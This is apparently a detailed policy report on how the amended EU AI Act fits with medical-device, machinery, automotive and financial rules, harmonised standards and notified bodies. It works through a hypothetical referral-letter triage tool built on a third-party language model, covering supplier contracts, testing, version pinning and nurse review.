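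If the Commission adopts an act on the last permitted day, the act may not enter into force until between November 2027 and February 2028. Device makers would then have six to nine months before the high-risk rules apply to them. They can reasonably start building event logs now, because an exemption from logging is very unlikely, but they have some reason to wait before writing new documents on matters that device law already covers.

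### What machinery makers gained

The European Union justified moving machinery by citing the risk of overlapping rules and the sector's "specific nature". The Commission still has to add AI requirements to machinery law that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its duties on quality systems, logs, monitoring and incident reports. This is stricter than the arrangement for cars, where the Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements into account.

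A robot maker will therefore probably still have to document its training data and test how the robot behaves in unusual conditions, though the main benefit is that it has only one law to follow.

It is less clear what happens to fundamental rights, because the Commission can add them only as "health and safety requirements". A robot whose camera is slower to detect people with darker skin could injure them, so this is clearly a safety problem. But if a voice-controlled machine often misunderstands workers with a foreign accent, the only result may be that they work more slowly and get worse appraisals. That unfairness is hard to address through a health and safety requirement.

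Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, a maker that follows the relevant horizontal standards harmonised under the AI Act is presumed to meet the AI requirements in machinery law.

### Should medical devices move too?

Medical devices were nearly treated the same way. The plan was part of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a wider revision of device law published on 16 December. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would have had to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed rules under device law, much as it does for cars.

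Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move devices to Section B, as Medical Device Network reports. The first attempt at a deal with the Council failed on 28 April, according to MedTech Europe (2026), the device industry's trade association, and the agreement reached in early May left devices in Section A. MedTech Europe says this happened because the Council wanted to keep the requirements of both laws.

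The revision of device law could still bring back the same change. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament planned to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026) reports that health ministers agreed on the Council's position on 8 December. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate a final text, and devices stay in Section A unless that text moves them.

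MedTech Europe wants the AI requirements written into device law, which it says would avoid overlapping obligations while keeping safety standards high. The German industry association ZVEI also expects this to prevent contradictions and double regulation, because device law would then describe the whole conformity assessment (E-HEALTH-COM, 2026).

The argument about assessment is weaker than it sounds, because device makers can already use one quality system, one technical file and one notified body for both laws. A better argument is that having two laws will keep raising new questions about how they fit together. For example, the maker of the triage tool must apply two tests to decide whether a retrained model needs a new assessment. If one law contained all the rules, legislators could replace the two tests with one.

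DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, claims in *AI omnibus* (2026) that machinery's move saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. It argues that medical technology companies, 95% of which it says are small firms, have missed out on similar relief.

DIGITALEUROPE bases the figure on Kilian, Jäck and Ebel's *European AI Standards* (2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI in different sectors, including the language-model company Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Such interviews are a good way to learn what companies struggle with, but they are weak evidence of what a typical machinery maker pays, let alone a device maker. The figure is also given as "up to", so it is a maximum rather than an average.

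A bigger problem is that much of the work may remain after the move. Suppose a company really would spend €600,000, including €450,000 on testing, logs and training data records. If the sector's law later requires the same work, moving to Section B saves at most €150,000.

Even a much lower cost could hurt a small company, though. Digital Poland's *We are at risk of regulatory failure* (2025) reports that small companies expect to spend up to €200,000 a year on the AI Act alone. For a company with sales of €2 million, that would be 10% of revenue. Device makers would spend this on top of what they already spend to comply with device law, which the European Commission found often imposes disproportionate costs.

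The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) objects that the phrase "taken into account" would allow the Commission to lower the requirements. It wants device law to contain the AI Act's requirements in full if devices leave Section A. It also wants the text to mention human oversight and the duties of deployers, such as hospitals.

Device law mainly addresses manufacturers, but the AI Act also places duties on deployers. For example, a hospital that uses high-risk AI must assign competent people to oversee it. If devices moved to Section B and device law didn't replace this duty, neither EU law would require the hospital to train anyone to use the triage tool's override button, even if the manufacturer had designed it well.

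Patients could also lose ways to challenge a system. The Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale. It also gives equality bodies access to an authority's documents on an AI system when their work requires it. Neither right would apply to high-risk AI in a Section B product. These rights may matter more than another safety test to patients who wait longer because of their ethnicity but suffer no injury.

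The testing industry also opposes the move. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned in September against using the revision of device law to remove devices from the AI Act. In *Medizinprodukte*, it then criticised the ministers' position of 8 December for reducing independent checks and weakening AI safety requirements. Testing companies have a commercial interest in keeping these checks because they earn money from them, just as device makers have a commercial interest in avoiding them.

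Much of this dispute depends on what device law would require after the move. Supporters can't easily promise both large savings and unchanged protection. If device law contained equivalent requirements, a deadline and duties for hospitals, patients would lose little, but companies would save little beyond the cost of dealing with two laws. Saving most of the €600,000 would almost certainly mean removing some real testing or documentation.

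Moving medical devices from Section A to Section B could also raise a new question about which assessment procedure applies to emergency triage software, which is both a medical device and on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The rule that the sector's procedure takes precedence covers only Section A products, so legislators would need to write a similar rule for Section B.

### Can one standard outrank another?

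The ISO/IEC Directives, the procedural rules for committees in both organisations, are meant to prevent conflicts between standards before publication. Anyone who proposes a new standard has to explain how it relates to existing ones and how the committee will limit duplication. Committees in related fields set up liaisons, such as those between SC 42 and the medical committees, and can form joint working groups. If two committees claim the same subject, the management boards of ISO and IEC can decide which one takes it on, and national members can appeal.

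These procedures divide work among committees. They don't determine whether a device maker should follow ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO 14971 where the two differ. No rule automatically gives the more specific voluntary standard priority, although a specific law often prevails over a general one.

A standard can, however, contain its own rule about which standard takes precedence. ISO 12100 covers the safety of machines in general, and other standards cover particular types, such as industrial robots. Where one of these differs from ISO 12100, the specific standard takes precedence for machines built to it. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, ISO/PAS 8800 gives vehicle-safety definitions precedence over SC 42's. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give ISO 14971 precedence, so a company that wants its medical criteria to prevail has to write that into its procedures.

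A European standard outranks national ones because members of CEN and CENELEC must withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. There is no general ranking between two European standards. Instead, the AI Act requires the Commission to specify that standards for the Act must be consistent with those for products covered by Annex I.

The Commission decides whether to cite a standard in the Official Journal. It can refuse, or exclude the parts that don't meet the law. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026) describes formal and informal ways the Commission influences how standards bodies work and what they produce.

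Law can override an international standard, as it has for medical devices. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 kept the international text but added annexes listing seven points where that text differed from EU device law. For instance, the standard allowed manufacturers to disregard negligible risks, while EU law required them to reduce all risks as far as possible. A manufacturer could follow the standard fully and still have more to do before selling its device in Europe.

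### Standards and guidelines for both laws

The European Union has now told the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and their sector's law together. A joint standard for medical software could describe a single risk process for both injuries and discrimination, and give a presumption of conformity with both laws. The triage tool's maker would find this more useful than two separate standards and a table matching their clauses.

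Joint standards may take a long time, though. They should build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited for each law, and EN 18286 is still the only one cited for the AI Act. Legislators set no deadline beyond "without undue delay". A device maker shouldn't count on having one by August 2028.

The wording of the request is also some evidence that EN 18286 can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It refers to a presumption for both Section 2 and Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 17 is in Section 3. Legislators apparently thought a standard could give a presumption for the duties in Section 3, although they left the narrower wording of Article 40(1) in place.

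Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose that horizontal standards set out the process and sector profiles add the thresholds. For example, a horizontal standard could require the maker to measure how often the system misses urgent letters for each group of patients, and a medical profile could set the highest acceptable rate. However, sector committees have so far avoided setting many such limits. ISO 14971 and ISO/PAS 8800 both let the company decide how much risk is acceptable, and a profile might do the same.

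The Commission also has to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the Act with the laws in Section A. They will cover how companies can integrate testing, documentation, risk management and quality systems, and should avoid duplication where possible. They are due one day before the delegated acts on equivalent sector rules. If the Commission publishes both at the deadline, it will advise companies on how to combine duties before Parliament and the Council have decided whether to accept the acts' limits on those duties.

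### What notified bodies decide

A notified body decides whether a product meets the law, but it doesn't rank standards either. The maker can choose how to show that the product complies. The triage tool's maker might use ISO 14971 for injuries and its own method for discrimination. The notified body then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and standards offer little guidance on discrimination.

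Two notified bodies could reasonably disagree about the same tool. The European Commission found that certification practices for medical devices already diverge across the EU. It wants the group that coordinates notified bodies to report directly to the MDCG, the group of national device authorities. That could make decisions more consistent, but only after several bodies have dealt with similar cases.

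Limited assessment capacity could be a more immediate problem. In December 2025, the EU had 51 notified bodies for medical devices and 19 for laboratory tests. These bodies normally need a separate designation to assess AI under the Act. The amended Article 43(3) lets bodies already authorised under a Section A law assess AI without that designation if authorities have checked their independence and their competence in AI, but they have to apply for it by 28 January 2028.

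It isn't entirely clear how long this temporary power lasts. A recital in the regulation's explanatory introduction limits it to 18 months from 27 July 2026, but Article 43(3) contains only the deadline for applying. Under the recital's limit, the power would end about six months before the high-risk rules apply to devices, so a notified body that applied in January 2028 and was still waiting in August could not assess the triage tool.

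The article's version is probably right, because a recital can help interpret a binding provision but can't override it. It also makes more practical sense. A device maker should still ask its notified body when that body expects to be designated, since a dispute over the recital could delay a product launch.

The designation must also cover the kind of AI being assessed. The regulation introduced codes for product types and technologies, with separate codes for image processing and for generative AI, which includes systems built on general-purpose models. A notified body with long experience of software that analyses X-rays may therefore need a wider designation before it can assess a triage tool built on a language model.

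Missing standards give notified bodies more influence in other sectors too. Some Section A laws let a maker avoid a notified body if it follows harmonised standards for its product. If the product includes high-risk AI, then to avoid one the maker must also follow harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. The Commission hasn't cited enough standards to cover those requirements, so a toymaker whose product includes high-risk AI would currently have to go to a notified body.

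### Regulators without a general AI law

The United States has no general federal AI statute, so federal agencies mostly apply the laws of their own sectors. For medical devices, the FDA keeps a list of standards that it recognises in whole or in part. A manufacturer that declares it follows a recognised standard may be able to submit less evidence on the points the standard covers. Anyone can ask the FDA to recognise a standard, and the agency has 60 days to decide.

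If one clause of a standard conflicts with device law or with another standard the FDA prefers, the FDA can use partial recognition to leave that clause out and recognise the rest. The FDA also reviews many devices itself, so it often both chooses the standards and decides whether the product is good enough. In the EU, the Commission chooses the standards and a notified body decides whether the product is good enough.

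The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. In 2023, the government set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked regulators to apply them within their existing powers. For many products, including medical devices, the government can designate standards, which gives them much the same legal effect as citation in the EU's Official Journal. Financial supervisors set their own expectations for lenders' models.

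For the triage tool, the three systems compare as follows:

| Decision | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do general AI duties apply? | Yes, from August 2028, unless legislators or the Commission change this | No general federal statute | No general statute |
| Who gives standards legal weight? | The Commission | The FDA | The government |
| Who reviews the product? | A notified body | The FDA | A UK approved body, or an EU notified body while the UK accepts EU certificates |

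Leaving decisions to sector regulators avoids many of the arguments over Annex I. An American device maker doesn't have to work out which of two federal laws governs its retrained model. But its regulator may have no power over harms outside its field, such as unfair waiting times. Discrimination laws also rarely require a company to test for bias before sale.

This approach also makes compliance harder for companies that sell to several industries. A company could need one set of evidence about a language-model tool for the FDA and another for bank examiners, even if both want to know how the tool treats minorities. Some American states also have their own AI laws, so companies can still face overlapping general and sector rules.

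### When a dispute reaches court

Suppose an EU authority orders the triage tool off the market because patients from one ethnic minority wait longer. The maker replies that it followed ISO 14971 and that nobody was injured. A court would have to decide whether the tool complied with the AI Act, and following ISO 14971 wouldn't excuse a breach.

National courts would hear most of these disputes and could ask the EU's Court of Justice what the Act means. An answer often takes more than a year. Since the high-risk rules start to apply to devices in August 2028, companies may not have a ruling on how the two laws apply together until 2030 or later.

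The Court of Justice can also review the Commission's decisions. If the Commission used Article 2(13) to remove the duty to keep event logs even though device law has no equivalent duty, a member state or the European Parliament could ask the court to annul the decision. A patients' group would find it much harder to bring that case, because EU law restricts when private parties can challenge such acts directly.

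## What do companies that build on general-purpose models do in practice?

A company that builds a regulated product on someone else's language model usually can't find out how the model was made. The published cases suggest that such companies test the finished product, limit the model to a narrow task and keep a person involved, but few surveys measure how many do this. The AI Act, as amended in 2026, will require model suppliers to give these companies more help. How much help depends on a contract that a small company may lack the bargaining power to negotiate.

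### How each sector treats a component it didn't make

Device rules apply to the whole development of a product, including the years before it had a medical purpose. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025) identifies this as a problem for medical products derived from general-purpose models, whose developers most likely didn't follow device rules. The maker of the hospital triage tool can document its own work from the first day, but not the model company's earlier work.

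IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, covers this situation with a category called software of unknown provenance (SOUP). SOUP is software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device or that lacks adequate development records. A maker may use it but must record the component's name, manufacturer and exact version. For software in classes B and C, the maker must also state what it needs the component to do and check the published list of known faults.

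This works well for an ordinary database library, which has a version number and a public list of bugs. A language model has nothing comparable. It may confuse a patient's symptoms with those of a relative mentioned in the same letter, but no supplier keeps a list of such mistakes. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* applies the SOUP category to open-source language models and concludes that their developers need to provide more documentation. A maker that uses a model over the internet has even less to examine, because it doesn't have a copy.

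Carmakers have two main routes under ISO 26262. A supplier can develop a component "out of context", meaning for no particular car. It follows the standard, writes down its assumptions about how carmakers will use the component, and leaves each carmaker to check that the assumptions hold. The other route is to qualify existing software by specifying what it must do, testing it under normal and faulty conditions, and listing its known errors. The qualification is valid only while the software stays unchanged.

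A general-purpose model fits neither route well, because its developer hasn't followed ISO 26262 and a carmaker would struggle to specify everything the model must do. Carmakers have mostly avoided the problem by keeping language models away from driving. When Volkswagen added ChatGPT to its voice assistant in 2024, for example, it said ChatGPT would have no access to vehicle data.

In EU finance, the main law on suppliers is DORA, which covers digital resilience and has applied since January 2025. It makes a bank fully responsible for the technology services it buys. The bank must keep a register of its contracts for these services, and any contract for a service that supports a critical or important function must include audit rights, an exit plan and notice of developments that could seriously affect the service. These rights are stronger than those IEC 62304 gives a device maker, but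 they mainly concern whether the service stays available and secure. A bank could use all of them and still not know whether the model treats applicants fairly.

Under DORA, supervisors also directly oversee the most important technology suppliers. Their first list, from November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that only develops AI models.

### When a new purpose creates a new provider

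Article 25 of the AI Act determines who is responsible when one company changes or builds on another's AI. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk (European Commission, *Article 25*).

The third case is the easiest to fall into by accident. Suppose a hospital has a general chatbot for writing emails, and a doctor configures it to rank patients waiting in the emergency department. *Essential Services*, a set of draft examples from the European Commission, lists tools intended to prioritise emergency patients as high-risk. The hospital could therefore go from being a deployer to being the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to document, test and monitor it.

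A bank could make the same mistake with a tool that only helps customers fill in loan applications. The Commission's examples exclude such a tool from the high-risk category, provided it plays no part in assessing applicants. If the bank then used the tool's answers to score applicants, it would change the tool's purpose to a high-risk one.

It is less clear whether a tool that ranks referral letters is high-risk. Referrals aren't emergencies, and a tool that a hospital makes for itself may not need a notified body. However, the Commission's draft also treats some systems that prioritise access to public services as high-risk, including one for allocating home care. A public hospital that ranks referrals with a chatbot should probably ask its regulator before assuming that the high-risk rules don't apply.

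Once the hospital becomes the provider, the chatbot company is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it has to help. The European Union listed three parts of this help when it amended Article 25 in July 2026:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the new provider meets its obligations;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

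The second item could be the most useful, because it would give the hospital something like the fault list that IEC 62304 assumes. All three items apply only where they are relevant to compliance, and the chatbot company can still protect its trade secrets.

The chatbot company owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital would then have all the duties of a provider and no right to documents. This gives the chatbot company an incentive to exclude high-risk uses in its terms, even if it expects some customers to ignore them.

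The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this tactic. Under the draft, an exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. If a company presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk, and the company is its provider from the start. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission is preparing separate ones on Article 25.

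### The written agreement with a model supplier

Unlike the hospital with the chatbot, the triage tool's maker buys a model and builds its own system around it. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a general-purpose model isn't an AI system by itself. It becomes part of one when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The duty to help when a system changes purpose therefore doesn't cover the model the maker bought.

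Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to the list of supplies. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how such an agreement would work for a model that anyone can download, since its developer may not know who uses it.

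The paragraph doesn't specify what the agreement must contain, and it has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use. The EU's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but using them would be voluntary. The duty takes effect only when the high-risk rules do.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how such agreements could work. Article 25(4) seems to call for an agreement between the maker and each supplier. One difficulty is that the maker may reach the model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr prefers a chain of agreements, in which the maker signs with the cloud company and the cloud company gets what it needs from the developer.

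The chain is more practical, especially for a system that calls many outside services while it runs. But the cloud company can't pass on what it never received, and Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) largely doesn't cover duties further up the chain. He also proposes that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses unless they knew about and accepted them. CERRE, the think tank that published his paper, received support for the project from members including Microsoft, which sells access to models and would benefit from narrower duties. Schnurr takes sole responsibility for his conclusions. His point about impractical contracts still seems right.

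Under Article 53 and Annex XII of the Act, model companies already have a separate duty to provide documentation to the companies that build on their models. It covers matters such as acceptable uses, input formats, and the type and origin of the training data. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* warns that a supplier, particularly one outside the EU, may not provide this documentation, and that the device maker may have no contractual way to force it to. The paper advises making the documentation a condition of the purchase. That is sensible, but it works only if the maker is willing to refuse the purchase and another supplier offers more documentation.

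### What model companies permit and sell

General-purpose models usually come with a statement that people shouldn't use them for clinical decisions, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Usage policies for companies that build products on these models are more permissive than that statement suggests. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, restricted medical and financial products without banning them altogether. They prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and automated high-stakes decisions on matters such as credit and medical care without human review.

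Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review certain outputs in fields such as healthcare and finance before they reach the customer. In 2025, the company clarified that this applies to consumer products, not to dealings between businesses. A nurse who uses the triage tool is a professional at a business customer, so the policy probably wouldn't require human review of each letter, though device law and the AI Act might.

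The same companies also sell to these sectors directly. Anthropic launched a version of its model Claude for financial services in July 2025, and both companies introduced healthcare products in January 2026. The healthcare products mainly help staff with tasks like searching medical literature and preparing documents. They come with privacy terms that hospitals need, but a medical device maker can't use those terms as evidence that the model ranks letters correctly. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't evidence of that either, because it covers how the supplier manages its AI.

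Healthcare marketing could make it harder for a model company to rely on an exclusion in its terms of use. If the company advertised a chatbot for deciding which patients to see first while its terms prohibited that use, the advertising would count for more than the terms under the Commission's draft guidelines. Advertising the same chatbot for writing discharge letters would be much less risky for the company.

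### What surveys and published cases show

A Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of financial firms, published in November 2024 and now two years old, found that 75% of the 118 respondents were using AI. A third of their AI uses came from outside suppliers, and 17% relied on foundation models, a term that covers most general-purpose models. While 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, 46% said they only partly understood it, which the survey linked largely to models from suppliers. Firms rated their own understanding, so they could understand less than they reported.

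A national survey of American hospitals, published by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, found that about 65% used predictive models. Most of those hospitals got the models from the company that supplied their patient-record software. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had tested accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. The data are from 2023 and mostly concern conventional prediction, but a hospital that doesn't test a simple risk score probably won't test a language model either.

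There doesn't seem to be a comparable survey of device makers or carmakers, but regulatory records offer some clues about devices. The consultancy Innolitics searched the public summaries of devices cleared through the FDA's main route, which compares a new device with one already on sale. In *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, it reports that only two summaries had used the term "foundation model" by 1 May 2026. One was for a tool from the company Aidoc that flags urgent findings on body scans.

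The count of two includes only summaries that use the term, so the number of devices could be higher. Aidoc's rib-fracture tool, cleared in December 2024, also came from a foundation model, according to a later company announcement. Aidoc describes the model as its own, so these devices are weak examples of what happens when a device maker depends on another company. IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM as a medical device* reports that the FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain such models, so better counts may follow.

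UpDoc, announced in June 2026, is a closer case. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* describes it as the first FDA-cleared software device with a language model that communicates with patients. The Congressional Research Service found no authorised device with generative AI that same month, but it may have just missed UpDoc. The software developer Topflight Apps explains that the FDA placed UpDoc in an existing category for drug-dose calculators. The model gives patients clinical instructions, but only within limits that a physician has set.

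UpDoc's makers therefore had to show only that a dose calculator with a conversational interface was safe enough, not that a language model can practise medicine. The triage tool's maker would find this harder to copy, because that tool relies entirely on the model to read the letter and judge its urgency.

The FDA's comparison of new devices with older ones has a weakness when products share a base model. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies that build new products on the same base model may present them as low-risk design changes, even when the changes significantly alter the risks. For example, two triage tools could use the same model but differ in every other way that matters to patients.

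Much of the remaining material is advice. *Can You Use the OpenAI API In Your Medical Device?* (2025), by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, describes a startup that wanted to use an outside model in a device that would probably be class IIa. OpenRegulatory asked someone at a notified body, very informally, and added comments from auditors in March 2026. The article can help a company prepare for an audit, but it doesn't establish what notified bodies accept in general. Innolitics and Topflight Apps also sell help with regulated software, so their recommendations are better read as suggestions than as descriptions of what most firms do.

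### Fixing the triage tool's purpose

Suppose the maker now builds the triage tool on a model it accesses through a cloud provider. It first writes down the tool's intended purpose, which is to propose how soon a specialist should see an adult patient, based on a family doctor's referral letter. This purpose excludes children and emergency patients.

ISO 14971 requires the maker to document the intended use and foreseeable misuse. The maker should keep that description consistent across its manual, contracts and advertising. If a salesperson demonstrates the tool in an emergency department, the maker's claim that emergency use is excluded becomes much less convincing.

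Adding an emergency module later could affect the rest of the product. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* says that under the Commission's draft guidelines, authorities may treat several connected AI systems as one. The whole system is then high-risk if any module has a use on the Act's list of sensitive uses. This would change little for a class IIa tool that is already high-risk, but a booking program sold with the module could become high-risk too.

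At this stage, the maker has no statement from the model company that the model suits the maker's purpose. The company has described the model as suitable for almost any purpose, so the maker has to produce the evidence that it suits this one.

### Asking the supplier for information

ISO 13485 requires the maker to set criteria for choosing suppliers and to check what it buys. Where applicable, the purchasing information must include a written agreement that the supplier will notify the maker of relevant changes before making them. Article 25(4) will also require the agreement on information and technical access.

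Schnurr lists information that suppliers may need to share for each duty in the Act. For the triage tool, the most useful requests, and what the maker could do after a refusal, are roughly these:

| AI Act duty | Request to the supplier | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Known risks, safeguards and the scope of testing | Assume that the model can fail in any way the maker can't rule out |
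| Data | Type of training data, quality checks and results of bias tests | Compare the tool's errors across groups of patients |
| Accuracy | How performance varies, and what makes it worse | Test on many kinds of letters |
| Logs | What the supplier records, and who can see it | Record every request and answer before it leaves the maker's system |
| Monitoring | Notice of changes and of incidents in other customers' products | Repeat the tests regularly |

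The substitutes work well for checking the tool's accuracy but poorly for checking the data behind it. A test can show that the tool ranks letters from members of one minority too low, but not whether the cause is the model company's training data or something the maker added. The maker also can't find out on its own about incidents in products made by the model company's other customers.

Schnurr suggests that suppliers could send their most sensitive information to an authority or a trusted third party instead of to each customer. The customer would get an assurance without seeing the documents. Article 25(4) doesn't currently provide a separate legal basis for this, although a contract could include a third party.

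### Testing the whole tool

The maker then tests the complete product, including its instructions to the model, the software that reads scanned letters and the screen that nurses use. IEC 62304 requires the maker to test the software as a system, device law requires clinical evidence, and the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

The test letters should come from hospitals and should never have appeared online. If the maker uses published examples, they may have been in the model's training data, which would inflate the results. The maker usually can't check this, because the supplier doesn't let it search that data.

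A language model can also give different answers to the same letter. Suppose the tool handles most urgent letters reliably, but 5% of them are ambiguous enough that it misses each one in 2% of attempts. In a test of 600 urgent letters, 30 are ambiguous. The chance that the tool makes no mistakes when it reads each letter once is:

0.98³⁰ = 0.55, or 55%

If it reads each letter ten times, the chance falls to:

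0.98³⁰⁰ = 0.002, or 0.2%

Repeating the test is an easy way to find unstable answers. It doesn't replace collecting more letters, because reading one letter ten times gives no information about diseases missing from the test set.

### Pinning the model version

After testing, the maker "pins" the version by setting the tool to always call the exact model that passed. IEC 62304 requires the maker to identify the version of a SOUP component, and ISO 13485 requires it to control design changes. A product name isn't enough for either standard if the supplier updates the model under the same name.

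Some suppliers don't disclose the exact version of their model or promise to keep it unchanged. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that researchers using these models record the supplier's version label and the dates of use, and keep the inputs and outputs where possible. The advice is for people reporting clinical studies, but it also suits device makers. A version label doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, because it relies on the supplier's word.

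The maker can check by running the same letters every night. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, Innolitics recounts asking the FDA in 2024 whether nightly tests would catch a cloud supplier that changed a model unannounced. The answer depends on how large the change is. If a new version ranks 2% of letters differently, the chance that at least one of 200 test letters reveals it is:

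1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98%

If it ranks only 0.1% differently, the chance is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

Nightly tests are good at catching a replaced model but bad at catching a subtle adjustment. Running the same 200 letters every night for a month barely improves the chance of catching an adjustment, because the affected letters may not be among them. The maker could rotate the letters, but it would also have to distinguish real changes from the model's normal variation.

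Pinning also stops working when the supplier retires the old version. If the supplier gives six months' notice and the maker needs nine months to test a replacement and get it approved, hospitals lose the tool for three months. The maker can negotiate for longer notice or keep a second model tested and ready. It could also run a downloadable model on its own computers, which would let it decide how long to keep a version but would not fill the gaps in the training records.

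### Limiting what the model can do

ISO 14971 puts safe design before warnings, so the maker should restrict what the model can do before relying on warnings in the manual. The maker could limit the model to four answers, "urgent", "soon", "routine" and "unclear", and require it to quote the sentence in the letter that supports its choice. Ordinary software would check that the quotation is in the letter and send anything irregular to a nurse.

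Innolitics has similarly advised companies to restrict the software around the model so that users can't use a medical device as if it were ChatGPT. UpDoc's physician-set limits follow the same principle. Such limits prevent strange outputs much better than wrong ones. For example, the model can quote a real sentence about back pain, miss the sentence about weight loss and choose "routine", and the software will accept the answer.

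The supplier's safety filters may also block a letter that describes abuse or self-harm, and those patients could be among the most urgent. If the filters blocked 0.5% of 100,000 letters a year, nurses would receive 500 extra letters, or about two each working day. Nurses could manage that number if the tool passed the letters on immediately, but leaving them in an error folder would be dangerous. The maker probably won't find a published blocking rate for referral letters, so it has to measure the rate itself.

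### Keeping human review

For the human oversight that the AI Act requires, the cheapest arrangement is for nurses to confirm the letters marked "urgent" and check a random sample of the rest. Unfortunately, a small sample finds very few misses. If the tool misses 10 urgent letters among the roughly 98,000 it ranks lower each year, a 2% sample would find:

10 × 0.02 = 0.2 missed letters a year, or one every five years

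To find one a year on average, nurses would have to read a tenth of the lower-ranked letters, or about 39 each working day. They would do better to focus on letters where repeated readings gave different ranks or where a simple word search found a worrying symptom. A small random sample is still worth keeping, because it can reveal kinds of mistakes nobody thought to search for.

The best evidence comes from patients' later diagnoses, which the hospital could compare with the tool's ranks. Both device law and the AI Act require monitoring after sale. If the hospital found that a patient with cancer had been ranked "routine", the maker could look up the letter, the model version and the answer in its own logs. It often couldn't see the supplier's logs because, as Schnurr notes, providers that reach a model over the internet typically have no access to them.

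The maker therefore needs a contract with the hospital for outcome data and another with the cloud company for technical help. The hospital has a clear reason to agree because its own patients benefit. The cloud company may have thousands of customers and little reason to investigate one misread letter, so the maker should agree with it on a contact person and a response time before the first hospital starts using the tool.

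## Where can responsibility for safety fall through?

Responsibility is most likely to fall through when a company's stated purpose for its software keeps the software outside sector law, or when news of a failure doesn't reach the company that made the model. The evidence for other possible gaps is thinner. Any gap created by the AI Act's new definition of a safety component is entirely hypothetical, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. In most of these cases, some company or hospital has a legal duty, but it lacks the information to carry it out or nobody outside checks its work.

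### Software that stays outside device law

Someone should show that a tool is safe enough before it influences a patient's care. In the United States, whether anyone has to show this to a regulator depends on whether the tool is a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exclusion. The software must meet four conditions:

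- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces;
- it works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results;
- it supports a health professional's decision without directing it;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

The January 2026 version is more lenient than the 2022 one. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that the FDA still treats software with a single specific recommendation as a device in principle, but no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This can benefit a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. The two lawyers also point out that the FDA made these changes without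 public comment, and they question whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety.

The hospital triage tool is a borderline case for FDA regulation. One of the FDA's examples of software it won't pursue sorts patients with chronic back pain into conservative care or referral to a surgeon. Software that decides whether to send a stroke patient to a specialist centre remains a device, because the decision is urgent. A tool that ranks every referral letter will handle both kinds of patient. Its maker could also struggle to meet the fourth condition, because the FDA recommends describing the data behind the algorithm and the maker doesn't know what data the language model was trained on.

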